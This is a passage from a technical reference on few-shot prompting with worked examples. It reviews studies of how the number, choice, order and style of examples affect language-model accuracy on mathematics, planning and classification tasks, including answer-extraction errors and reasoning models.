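Models therefore seem to both recognize tasks they already know and learn from the examples, and larger models do more learning. This helps explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments, which mostly used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. Pan and colleagues note that a model might be translating arbitrary labels back into concepts it already has, such as positive and negative, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context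 Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger.

A similar shift from recognition to learning occurs when examples include written steps. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested examples with faulty steps, such as swapped plus and minus signs, and others with correct steps but wrong answers. Four or five such examples made little difference, as in 2022, but 40 cut accuracy on GSM8K by about half. On a yes-or-no task about coin flips, an 8-billion-parameter model learned from the wrong answers to give the opposite of the correct one. Many bad examples can thus override what a model knows, but 40 good ones may not help as much as bad ones hurt, because they may only show what the model would have done anyway.

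### Stronger models and a scoring error

By 2025, models wrote out steps readily when a prompt asked for them, so it was unclear whether worked examples still added anything. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets, which have 1,319 and 5,000 problems. Their models were:

- Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters
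- Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion parameters
- Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters
- Ministral-8B
- the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, for comparison

Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The comparison was therefore between this instruction alone and the same instruction with examples.

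Models scored higher on GSM8K with the eight examples from Wei and colleagues than without them, so the examples at first seemed to help. But the scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer. In one output from a prompt without examples, the model correctly concluded that a walker named Marissa must cover the remaining distance at a speed of \boxed{6}, but the software recorded 12 and marked the answer wrong.

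The library problem shows how this can happen. Suppose a model ends its solution like this:

> There are now 28 + 15 = \boxed{43} chairs, which is 3 more than the original 40.

Software that takes the last number as the answer records 40. The worked examples all ended with "So the answer is" and the number, which made models more likely to end with the answer.

Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the number in the box, and the scores without examples rose above those with examples. In this first comparison they corrected only the zero-shot scores, which put the other prompts at a disadvantage. Later comparisons used the corrected scoring for all prompts and gave similar results. They used seven methods to choose examples from the training sets, and most models did no better than zero-shot, or did worse. Where prompts with examples scored higher on GSM8K, the difference was about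 0.2 points, or two or three problems.

They went back to the original scoring and replaced parts of each example with "xxx" to see which part had caused the apparent gain. They masked the question first, then the question and the solution, and finally the closing phrase as well. Accuracy fell at each stage. Some of the benefit remained when only the closing phrase was left, but accuracy returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level when everything was masked. This fits the idea that the examples mainly showed the model how to end its output.

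The eight examples date from 2022 and may be too easy for newer models, so Cheng and colleagues tried solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1's solutions are long and often recheck earlier steps, so each prompt included at most four. The new examples generally worked better than the old ones. With six examples from Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MATH than it did zero-shot. In most cases, however, zero-shot prompts did as well or better, and the models didn't imitate R1's checking.

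The accuracy of Qwen2.5 models also stayed about the same in most settings when Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. With half the tokens replaced, the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better than with intact examples.

Worked examples can change many of a model's answers with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were on both lists. If the model had ignored the examples, it would have made nearly the same mistakes both times. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless concluded that strong models tend to ignore worked examples, and they found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the examples little weight in its attention layers.

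Under the corrected scoring, Llama 2 7B, Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B gained significantly from examples, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen-7B is more than four times as large as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many written solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

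The study covers only two mathematics tests, and the strongest models had little room to improve on one of them, GSM8K. Each score comes from a single run with greedy decoding. The study reports only on instruction-tuned models, because base models often repeated themselves or ignored the instructions in early trials. The results show that examples rarely help capable models with problems they already know how to solve, but leave open whether examples help when a model lacks something it needs to solve the problem.

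### Other errors in answer extraction

Taking the last number isn't always the worst rule. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of GSM8K outputs from Qwen3-8B in three ways:

| Rule for finding the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last number in the output | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 87.87% |
| Looser search for certain phrases and equals signs | 54.59% |

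The choice of rule can reverse which model scores higher. *vSkipper* (2026) compares a model with a modified version that skips some of its layers. The modified version sometimes added a line about its confidence. For example, it wrote "Confidence: 95%" after the answer 594, and the last-number rule extracted 95. The original model often left out the answer marker that the strict rule looks for, or wrote something like "$21" after it, so the strict rule found no answer in 20.5% of its outputs. The modified version scored 5.53 points worse than the original under the last-number rule and 5.31 points better under the strict rule. *vSkipper* therefore applies the strict rule to both models wherever it finds an answer, and the last-number rule everywhere else.

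In an audit, *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found correct answers among the outputs that a strict rule had rejected. It warns that the last-number rule can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Such errors are a particular risk when researchers test examples, because examples change how outputs end. A rule that suits the endings in the examples will favour the few-shot prompt.

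A tight limit on output length could make short worked examples look helpful just because they tend to produce short solutions, so more outputs reach an answer before the cutoff. When Verma allowed Qwen3-8B only 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of its GSM8K outputs and the model scored 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%.

### When examples supply something missing

Examples are more useful when the model has no other way of knowing what to write. Kreikemeyer, Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Using (Not so) Large Language Models for Generating Simulation Models*, had models translate English descriptions into a small formal language for reaction networks. These networks describe how populations change, whether of molecules, animals or infected people. If A turns into B by way of C, and B then decays at a rate of 4.2, the correct output is:

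```
A -> C @ k0;
C -> B @ k1;
B -> @ 4.2;
```

The prompt's instructions didn't explain the notation, so the model had to work out from the examples that each line is one reaction, that the rate comes after the @ sign, that an unknown rate gets a name starting with k, and that B disappears when nothing follows the arrow.

GPT-4o translated 86% of 200 test descriptions correctly with five examples and reached 99% with more. Its early mistakes reflected gaps in the examples. With five, it scored 95% on ecology and epidemiology but only 68% on systems biology, which had one example. Gains levelled off after 20 to 30 examples. Smaller models did worse, and Mistral 7B reached only about half the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, so having the information in the prompt wasn't enough alone.

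These examples had no written steps and mostly conveyed notation. The GPT-4o results are therefore better evidence that a model can learn the conventions of an unfamiliar language from examples than that it can learn a new way of reasoning from them. A written description of the grammar might convey much of the same information in less space.

Base models lack training in following instructions. The Alice AI team at Yandex (2026), in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, found that longer worked examples generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500, though the effect varied by model. On harder problems, examples could limit how long a model reasoned. The team therefore left out examples for tests such as AIME and counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

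The base model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base evidently had useful mathematical ability but seems to have needed worked examples to show it. With long worked examples in the prompt, it scored 80.7% on MATH-500, close to the 81.9% scored by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. On harder tests without examples, the DeepSeek model scored close to zero on all of them, while the Qwen model solved 96.7% of the AIME 2026 problems within 32 attempts.

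Yang and colleagues also compared short and long examples. The short ones were those of Wei and colleagues, and the long ones in this table came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model:

| Model | GSM8K, short | GSM8K, long | MATH-500, short | MATH-500, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 26.8% | 34.5% | 11.2% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 77.0% | 62.0% | 26.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 81.0% | 87.8% | 31.0% | 42.5% |
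| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 83.2% | 85.3% | 59.0% | 63.8% |

Long examples did better than short ones in seven of the eight comparisons, including three of the four with instruction-tuned models. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues, who found that long examples usually beat the old short ones but rarely beat using no examples. The short examples may have limited the length of the instruction-tuned models' reasoning, which would explain some of their gain from long ones.

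### Teaching a method

The most ambitious use of a worked example is to teach a model a procedure it can't yet carry out. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* with Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about moving blocks into a given arrangement. In their simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to list the blocks from the bottom up. The examples had 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20.

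They compared prompts that ranged from very general to very specific. The most general worked examples explained why each action in a plan was allowed, which applies to any planning problem. Others taught a method for all of Blocksworld, which is to take every stack apart and then build the goal. The most specific taught only how to stack blocks that start on the table. Accuracy on 261 of these stacking problems was:

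| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| No examples, "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Worked examples, any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Worked examples, all of Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Worked examples, stacking from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that worked examples help only when they are nearly identical to the problem. The general Blocksworld method did almost as well as the specific one for two of the models, and much better for Claude 3 Opus. Their stronger evidence is that accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the procedure stayed the same.

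Stechly and colleagues also looked at whether this kind of decline comes from small errors building up. In a separate task, GPT-4-Turbo had to simplify long nested expressions, such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), one operation at a time. It got all 118 possible single-digit calculations right on their own but failed on long expressions. They took this to mean that it hadn't learned the procedure. But each step also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying the rest of the expression correctly, which the single calculations don't test.

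Tracking a coin through a series of flips was an exception. With worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems with one to four flips, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until problems reached 31 flips. But the examples may not have taught it much, because prompting it with "let's think step by step" instead worked almost as well, scoring 95.7% overall compared with 98.9% with the examples.

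*Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) reports more success with Blocksworld, using examples that gave a problem and its finished plan without any reasoning. On problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 35% with one example to about 48% with 40, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from near zero to 43% with 200. On hard problems, easy examples helped more than hard ones, which is difficult to explain if examples have to match the problem closely. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (2025) likewise reports that well-chosen examples with three to seven blocks improved performance on problems with 8 to 20.

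Even so, the models in the DeepMind study failed on more than half of the Blocksworld problems. Fine-tuning worked much better than putting examples in the prompt. A version of Gemini 1.0 that Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned on optimal plans solved 96% of the problems with three to seven blocks.

Blocksworld is also becoming a poor test of whether examples can teach something new, because models may already know the puzzle. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes a model that treated an unordered list of facts about blocks as a set of towers, probably because it had seen Blocksworld before, so the researchers rewrote the puzzle. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a robot has to learn from an example which slot suits which size of object. The objects and movements are familiar from training but this kind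 of rule is not, so success would depend on learning the rule from the example.

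## How the number, choice and order of examples change accuracy

A model should need only a few examples to recognise a task, but it may need many to learn a method. In practice, accuracy often rises over the first few examples and then levels off, and sometimes it falls. The best number depends on the model, the task, and the choice and order of the examples.

### Where the curve peaks

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, tested seven models with 0 to 160 examples. The models had to decide whether a software requirement was functional (what the program must do) or non-functional (how fast, secure or reliable it must be). Tang and colleagues chose the examples in three ways:

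- at random
- by embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the examples closest to the question
- by TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight

TF-IDF worked best for every model except Llama 3.2 3B, which did best with random examples. On the larger of the two datasets, the models followed four different curves with TF-IDF selection:

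| As the number of examples grew | Models |
|---|---|
| Peak at about 5 to 20, then a gradual decline | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B |
| Rise, then a plateau | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Continued gains | Mistral 7B |
| Decline from the start | Llama 3.2 3B |

The decline may not come only from the number of examples. Selecting by similarity adds the closest matches first, so each further example is less relevant than the ones before it. The task is also to sort short texts into two classes without any written steps, so the study is only indirect evidence about multi-step reasoning.

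The best number also varies a lot between small models on another classification task. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, gave five models 0 to 15 examples and asked whether one sentence follows from another. These numbers of examples gave the best scores on their three datasets:

| Model | QNLI | MNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
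| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The exact number of examples that scored best means little, because in some cases a prompt with very few examples was nearly as accurate. How accuracy changes as examples are added can matter more. On MNLI, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell sharply with one to five examples, but with 15 it matched Gemma 2's. Testing no more than five examples would have made it look as if examples severely harm this model's performance.

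Accuracy on multi-step problems can peak with a single example. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers from scratch on chains of letters with values. In one chain, B is always A + 1 and C is always B + 2, so A = 100 leads to B = 101 and C = 103. The training texts contained only short pieces of each chain, mixed with unrelated letters, but the models had to produce the whole chain in the test. Without an example, they computed the values correctly but almost never put the letters in the right order. Accuracy rose sharply with one example of a full chain, which showed the order, and levelled off or fell with two to four.

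Yin and Wang argue that a second example adds no information, because it shows the same order again, while each extra full chain makes the prompt less like the short pieces in the training data. To test this, they shortened the test chains to nearly the length of the training pieces, and accuracy no longer fell as examples were added. Large language models have seen many complete solutions in training, so this mismatch may not arise for them. The first point applies more widely, since examples that all convey the same thing soon add nothing.

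### Up to 128 worked examples

Chung and colleagues tested much longer prompts, with up to 128 worked examples. They used four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) and four reasoning models (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1). The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and DetectiveQA (a set of questions about detective novels).

On classification tests, where the examples had no written steps, the instruction-tuned models improved steadily as examples were added. On the reasoning problems, their accuracy was unstable and often fell, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The reasoning models generally improved with more examples. Qwen3-14B solved 66.18% of the geometry problems from MATH with 16 examples and 73.07% with 128, while using 24% fewer thinking tokens.

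The scores in between make the improvement look less regular. This table also includes GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model that Chung and colleagues added later in the study:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.18% | 65.76% | 65.14% | 73.07% |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.67% | 87.96% | 86.30% | 90.93% |
| Qwen3-14B, DetectiveQA | 75.97% | 74.03% | 70.78% | 72.73% |
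| GPT-5.2, geometry | 75.99% | 74.74% | 75.37% | 75.78% |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.63% | 91.11% | 88.56% | 91.48% |
| GPT-5.2, DetectiveQA | 80.52% | 82.47% | 83.77% | 85.71% |

Qwen3-14B's geometry score stayed flat up to 64 examples and rose only with the last doubling, while its DetectiveQA score fell. GPT-5.2 improved steadily on DetectiveQA but not on geometry. Chung and colleagues also repeated some tests with new examples and averaged the results over five orders. In these tests, Qwen3-14B's number theory score rose steadily from 86.33% to 91.19%. But among the instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B also gained on geometry, from 23.55% with 16 examples to 32.78% with 90, while Qwen2.5-14B stayed between 57% and 59%. The two kinds of model therefore tend to differ, but with several exceptions.

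The lack of zero-shot scores is a larger gap in the evidence. The tables start at 16 examples, so higher accuracy at 128 examples than at 16 doesn't show that using examples is better than using none. The first 16 might have lowered accuracy, and the next 112 might only have made up the loss.

Chung and colleagues believe that the reasoning models learn procedures from the examples. To test this, they kept each example's question and answer but replaced its steps with those from the first example, so nearly every example had the wrong steps. This made almost no difference with 16 examples, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.07% to 70.56% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.01% to 65.76%.

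The correct steps therefore helped, but not much for the smaller model. Between 16 and 128 examples, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with correct steps and 8.1 points with wrong ones, so most of its improvement must have had another cause. The shorter thinking phase could mean that the model had learned a method and needed less work to apply it, but a long prompt can also shorten thinking on its own. Even with 128 examples, Qwen3-14B still needed its thinking phase, scoring only 65.76% on geometry when it was turned off.

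### Choosing examples by similarity

The most common way to choose examples is to look for questions similar to the new one. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, and software ranks the candidates by cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. On BANKING77, a set of short banking queries, Chung and colleagues found that the most similar examples worked better than the least similar ones. This makes sense for classification, since similar queries often have the same label.

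On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, by contrast, the most similar examples did worse than both the least similar ones and an unselected set. These results are averages over five models, but the pattern was the same when reasoning and instruction-tuned models were considered separately.

Two problems can look alike and still need different methods. In one geometry question, a right triangle has sides of 60 and 80, and the altitude from its right angle divides the hypotenuse into two parts. Finding the length of one part takes similar triangles or a calculation with areas. The example that the software retrieved also has a diagram full of right triangles, but they all have a 60-degree angle, and its solution halves a length twice, which would give a wrong answer to the first question.

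The order of the examples may have contributed to the difference. Chung and colleagues listed the similar examples from most to least similar and the dissimilar ones from least to most similar, so the best match was furthest from the question in the similar set and nearest to it in the dissimilar set. Still, the result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that elaborate ways of choosing examples rarely beat using no examples on mathematics.

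### Diversity, number of steps and author

Selecting examples only for similarity can also fill a prompt with near-duplicates. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier selection method picked two problems about work and time that needed much the same steps from AquaRat, a set of algebra word problems. From FinQA, a set of questions about company finances, the same method picked two examples that both computed a median. These cases don't show how much the repetition lowers accuracy.

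One remedy, which Cheng and colleagues list among existing methods, is maximal marginal relevance. It picks examples one at a time and gives each remaining candidate c the score

λ · sim(c, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(c, s)

where q is the new question, s runs over the examples already in the prompt, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Suppose λ is 0.5. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.9 to an earlier pick scores 0. One with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.25 and goes into the prompt instead.

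Another common piece of advice is to prefer examples with many steps. Jiang, Shakeri and colleagues (2023), in *RESPROMPT*, provide some evidence against it. The eight examples that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 mostly take one to three steps. Jiang and colleagues replaced them with problems that covered a wider range of steps, and then rewrote the solutions to the same new problems so that each step repeated the earlier results it used. In the library problem from the start of this reference, the last step would read "28 chairs left after the removal + 15 chairs in the 3 stacks = 43 chairs". The GSM8K scores were:

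| Examples | LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, mostly 1–3 steps | 52.2% | 57.3% |
| New, with a wider range of steps | 47.1% | 52.7% |
| New, with earlier results repeated | 58.4% | 65.3% |

The new problems differed from the old ones in more than their number of steps, so the drop of about five points in the second row may have other causes. The second and third rows are easier to compare because they use the same problems. Rewriting the solutions raised accuracy by more than 11 points for both models, even though LLaMA 65B's context window had room for only five of the rewritten examples instead of eight. Here, showing clearly how the steps depend on each other made more difference than the number of steps. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may need less help keeping track of earlier results.

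Accuracy can also depend on who wrote the solutions in the examples. Chung and colleagues replaced the datasets' solutions with ones the tested model had written. With 128 examples, this raised Qwen3-14B's average on number theory from 91.19% to 94.44%. With 16 examples, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on geometry from 23.55% to 35.57%, even though they had deliberately chosen solutions with wrong final answers. They infer that a model makes better use of steps that resemble its own writing.

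They also say that a model's own solutions work better as examples than those of a stronger model, but their results are mixed. On number theory, Qwen3-8B did better with Qwen3-14B's solutions when it had 16 or 32 examples. It did better with its own solutions when it had 64 or 128, by 7 points with 128.

Even closely related examples can lower accuracy if they keep a model from recalling relevant knowledge. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts in five areas of science. Ten examples with only inputs and outputs lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 72.7% in one area and from 66.0% to 59.8% in another, but raised it from 55.3% to 68.7% in a third. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in the other two. Ten worked examples of related tasks recovered only part of the two losses, reaching 77.5% and 62.2%. When the examples gave the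 formula and derivation for the task itself, accuracy was at least 98.6% in all five areas, but the model could just copy the procedure.

### The pull of recent and frequent answers

The order of examples greatly affected the accuracy of early models. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four examples and had it classify film reviews as positive or negative. Reordering the examples raised its accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

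Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to two biases. The model tended to predict labels that were frequent in the prompt and labels that appeared near its end. The second bias could override the first. After three positive examples followed by one negative example, the model labeled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. With a single example, it often repeated that example's label, which is one reason one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

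The model also favored answers from the prompt on questions without a fixed set of labels. On factual questions with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the prompt, when only 24.7% should have. It overused the last example's answer by 16.1 percentage points and the first example's by 8.5.

Zhao and colleagues found a simple correction for classification. They replaced the new review with "N/A", which has no sentiment, and recorded the probability the model gave each label. In one case, it gave "positive" 61.8%. They then divided the model's later probabilities for each label by the one recorded for "N/A", so that "positive" wins only if the model originally gives it more than 61.8%. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it depend less on the choice of examples.

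Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on models from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. No order was good in general, and one scored 88.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. The rankings of the 24 orders on GPT-3 models of 2.7 and 175 billion parameters had a correlation of only 0.05. Adding more examples raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation. Larger models varied less on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion model and 0.6 for the largest, but the largest still varied by 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

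The label of a single example can still skew the answers of some newer small models. Dikaios and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on MNLI, which has three equally common labels. When they gave the model one example labeled "neutral", about 61% of its answers would have had to change to match the true label proportions, compared with 26% when they gave it no example. The example's label had no significant effect on Mistral 7B on any of the three datasets tested.

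### How much order matters in mathematics

Word problems rarely share an answer, so repeating a recent one should be less of a temptation. The order of the examples still affects accuracy, though much less than in the early classification tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models with 10 sets of examples in 10 orders each. They measured how much accuracy varied when only the order changed and when only the examples changed:

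| | Standard deviation from order, in points | Standard deviation from choice of examples, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All models and tests | 1.97 | 2.25 |
| GSM8K | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| MATH | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5 nano, all tests | 2.34 | 1.98 |

Overall, the order of the examples mattered almost as much as the choice of examples, but it mattered less in mathematics. GPT-5 nano, the only closed model in the study, was more sensitive to order than to choice. Its answers can also differ between runs of the same prompt, so some of that variation may not be due to order.

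With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best and worst of ten random orders will typically differ by about four points. When a study compares zero-shot prompting with one fixed list of examples, a difference of a point or two might therefore disappear or change sign if the same examples were put in another order.

Chung and colleagues report that sensitivity to example order grows with the number of worked examples, whereas in classification it shrinks. They measured it by shuffling the same examples five times. When they repeated the test with new examples, the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-14B on geometry rose from 0.83 points with 16 examples to 1.58 with 90, but for Qwen3-14B on number theory it fell from 0.86 with 16 to 0.76 with 128. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the growth is plausible for some models but not established as a rule.

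### Searching for a good order

Trying every order becomes impossible as the number of examples grows. Four examples have 24 orders, eight have 40,320, and 32 have about 2.6 × 10³⁵. For classification, Lu and colleagues suggested having the model generate new inputs, then looking for orders that spread its predictions evenly across the labels, since bad orders tended to make it favour one label. This improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms. But as Batorski and Swoboda (2026) explain in *PLR*, such methods need a finite list of possible answers, which GSM8K problems don't have.

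Another way to choose an order is to score several on questions with known answers. Li and colleagues did this with 128 random orders of eight examples. For mathematics and other open-ended questions, trying 64 to 100 orders was enough to find one with over 95% of the accuracy of the best order in the sample. But an order that worked well on GSM8K was no better than a random one on MATH, so each task needs its own search.

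Batorski and Swoboda make the search more efficient by giving each example a score that sets how likely it is to come early. Their software draws orders at random according to these scores, tests them, adjusts the scores to make orders similar to the best ones more likely, and repeats. With 32 examples, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five classification tests from 74.25% to 76.93%. They also report gains in mathematics.

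Chung and colleagues' method needs no test questions. It rests on the idea that examples should lead gradually from one to the next, as in a textbook. They treat an ordered list as a path through the vectors e₁, e₂, … of the examples, and measure how sharply the path turns at each one:

θᵢ = arccos( (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (|eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| |eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ|) )

The angle is zero if the path goes straight on and 180 degrees if it doubles back. Among random orders of 128 examples, those with smaller total turns tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.547 between turning and accuracy. Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a smooth path as follows:

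1. An embedding model turns each worked example, including its steps and answer, into a vector.
2. For every pair of examples, the software computes the distance between them as a fraction of the largest distance in the set.
3. It estimates how sharply the path would turn after that pair. To do so, it finds the other example nearest to the midpoint of the two, measures the turn towards it and scales the angle to lie between 0 and 1.
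4. It adds the distance and the turn to get the cost of placing the two examples next to each other.
5. It looks for a cheap round trip through all the examples. It begins at one of them, always moves to the cheapest next one, and then reverses stretches of the route wherever that lowers the cost.
6. It cuts the round trip at its longest link to get a list. It does this from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest list.

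The third step is only a rough guide, because the example nearest to the midpoint usually won't be the next one in the final list. But the whole procedure for 128 examples takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

The largest gain was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples, where accuracy rose from 75.37% to 80.79%. Across all 24 combinations of model, task and number of examples, the new order did better than the original in 18, the same in one and worse in five, with an average gain of about 1.6 points. Each gain or loss is measured against a single original order, so it depends partly on how good that order was.

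A second comparison used the same examples in an order that kept neighbours close together but made the path through them turn sharply. The smooth order gave higher accuracy in all 16 cases, by up to 7.7 points. This is good evidence that smoothness matters, though it partly shows that an order deliberately made to turn sharply lowers accuracy.

With a smooth order, GPT-5.2 also did best on geometry with the fewest examples. Its accuracy fell from 81.21% with 16 examples to 75.99% with 128, which made the prompt eight times as long.

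### Training on worked examples

How a model responds to examples also depends on the examples in its training. Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained transformers on made-up tasks in which each prompt had its own hidden rule. One 12-layer model, trained only on examples that showed their steps, got about 93% of new tasks right when all 39 examples in the prompt showed steps, but only 18% when none did. A model trained on a mix, with steps in about a third of the examples on average, still scored 78% when the prompt showed no steps.

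They also tested the idea with a task in which real language models had to work out from examples how to transform invented words. Eight models from the Qwen2.5 family, including two trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, all scored zero, even with 39 worked examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model reached 67%. Without fine-tuning, the choice between worked and answer-only examples made no difference.

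## Worked examples in prompts for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one, so it doesn't need worked examples to make it reason step by step, and they may even lower its performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompts consistently made R1 perform worse. It advises users to describe the problem directly, specify the answer format and leave out examples.

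No figures accompany the remark, but DeepSeek acted on it in its own tests by removing the examples from the few-shot prompts for MMLU-Pro and two Chinese tests. The prompt for DROP, a reading test, kept its three examples, and R1 scored 92.2, the best of six models. DeepSeek reports no zero-shot score for comparison, so this result neither supports nor contradicts the remark.

R1's training suggests one possible reason. DeepSeek first trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, from a base model. Each prompt contained an instruction to think before answering and a question, but no examples. The model produced 16 outputs per question, and DeepSeek rewarded those with a correct answer in the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew much longer. R1 itself went through further stages, but a model trained this way mostly practises solving a problem from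 the question alone.

DeepSeek also argues that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model benefits from. Short human solutions in a prompt could then lead a reasoning model to check and rethink less. If that were the only problem, R1's own long solutions should work better as examples than human ones.

### Long solutions to similar problems

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried such solutions. They took 114,000 problems with solutions by R1 and used an embedding model to retrieve the ones most similar to each test question. They tested three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and two distilled models of 7 and 32 billion, which are smaller models fine-tuned on the outputs of a larger one, in this case R1. The examples were therefore in the same style as the distilled models' training data.

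Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests:

| | Change with one example, in points | Change with three examples, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about −6 to −16 | as much as −35 |
| GPQA Diamond | −1 to −5 | −4 to −8 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Adding one example lowered scores by the equivalent of two to five problems, and adding three lowered them by more than ten in the worst case. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, which reduces random variation from sampling, but the results still depend on the same 30 problems. The consistent decline across models and tests is therefore better evidence than the size of any one drop.

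The scores without examples look sound. In a later experiment in the same paper, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% on GPQA Diamond and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.5%, close to DeepSeek's published scores of 49.1% and 59.1%.

The loss with three examples may come partly from a lack of room for the model's own reasoning. The retrieved chains of thought for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, and the written answers added another 751. Wang and colleagues limited the context to about 32,000 tokens, so three examples of average length left roughly 11,000 for the model's own work. On competition problems from 2024, R1 used 8,793 thinking tokens on average and more than 18,000 on the hardest, so some chains would have run out of room before reaching an answer. One example left about 25,000 tokens, so lack of room is a weaker explanation for the smaller losses in that case.

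### How a correct example can mislead

Wang and colleagues split the model's work into thinking and answering. If x is the question, z the thinking, y the answer and D the set of examples, then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

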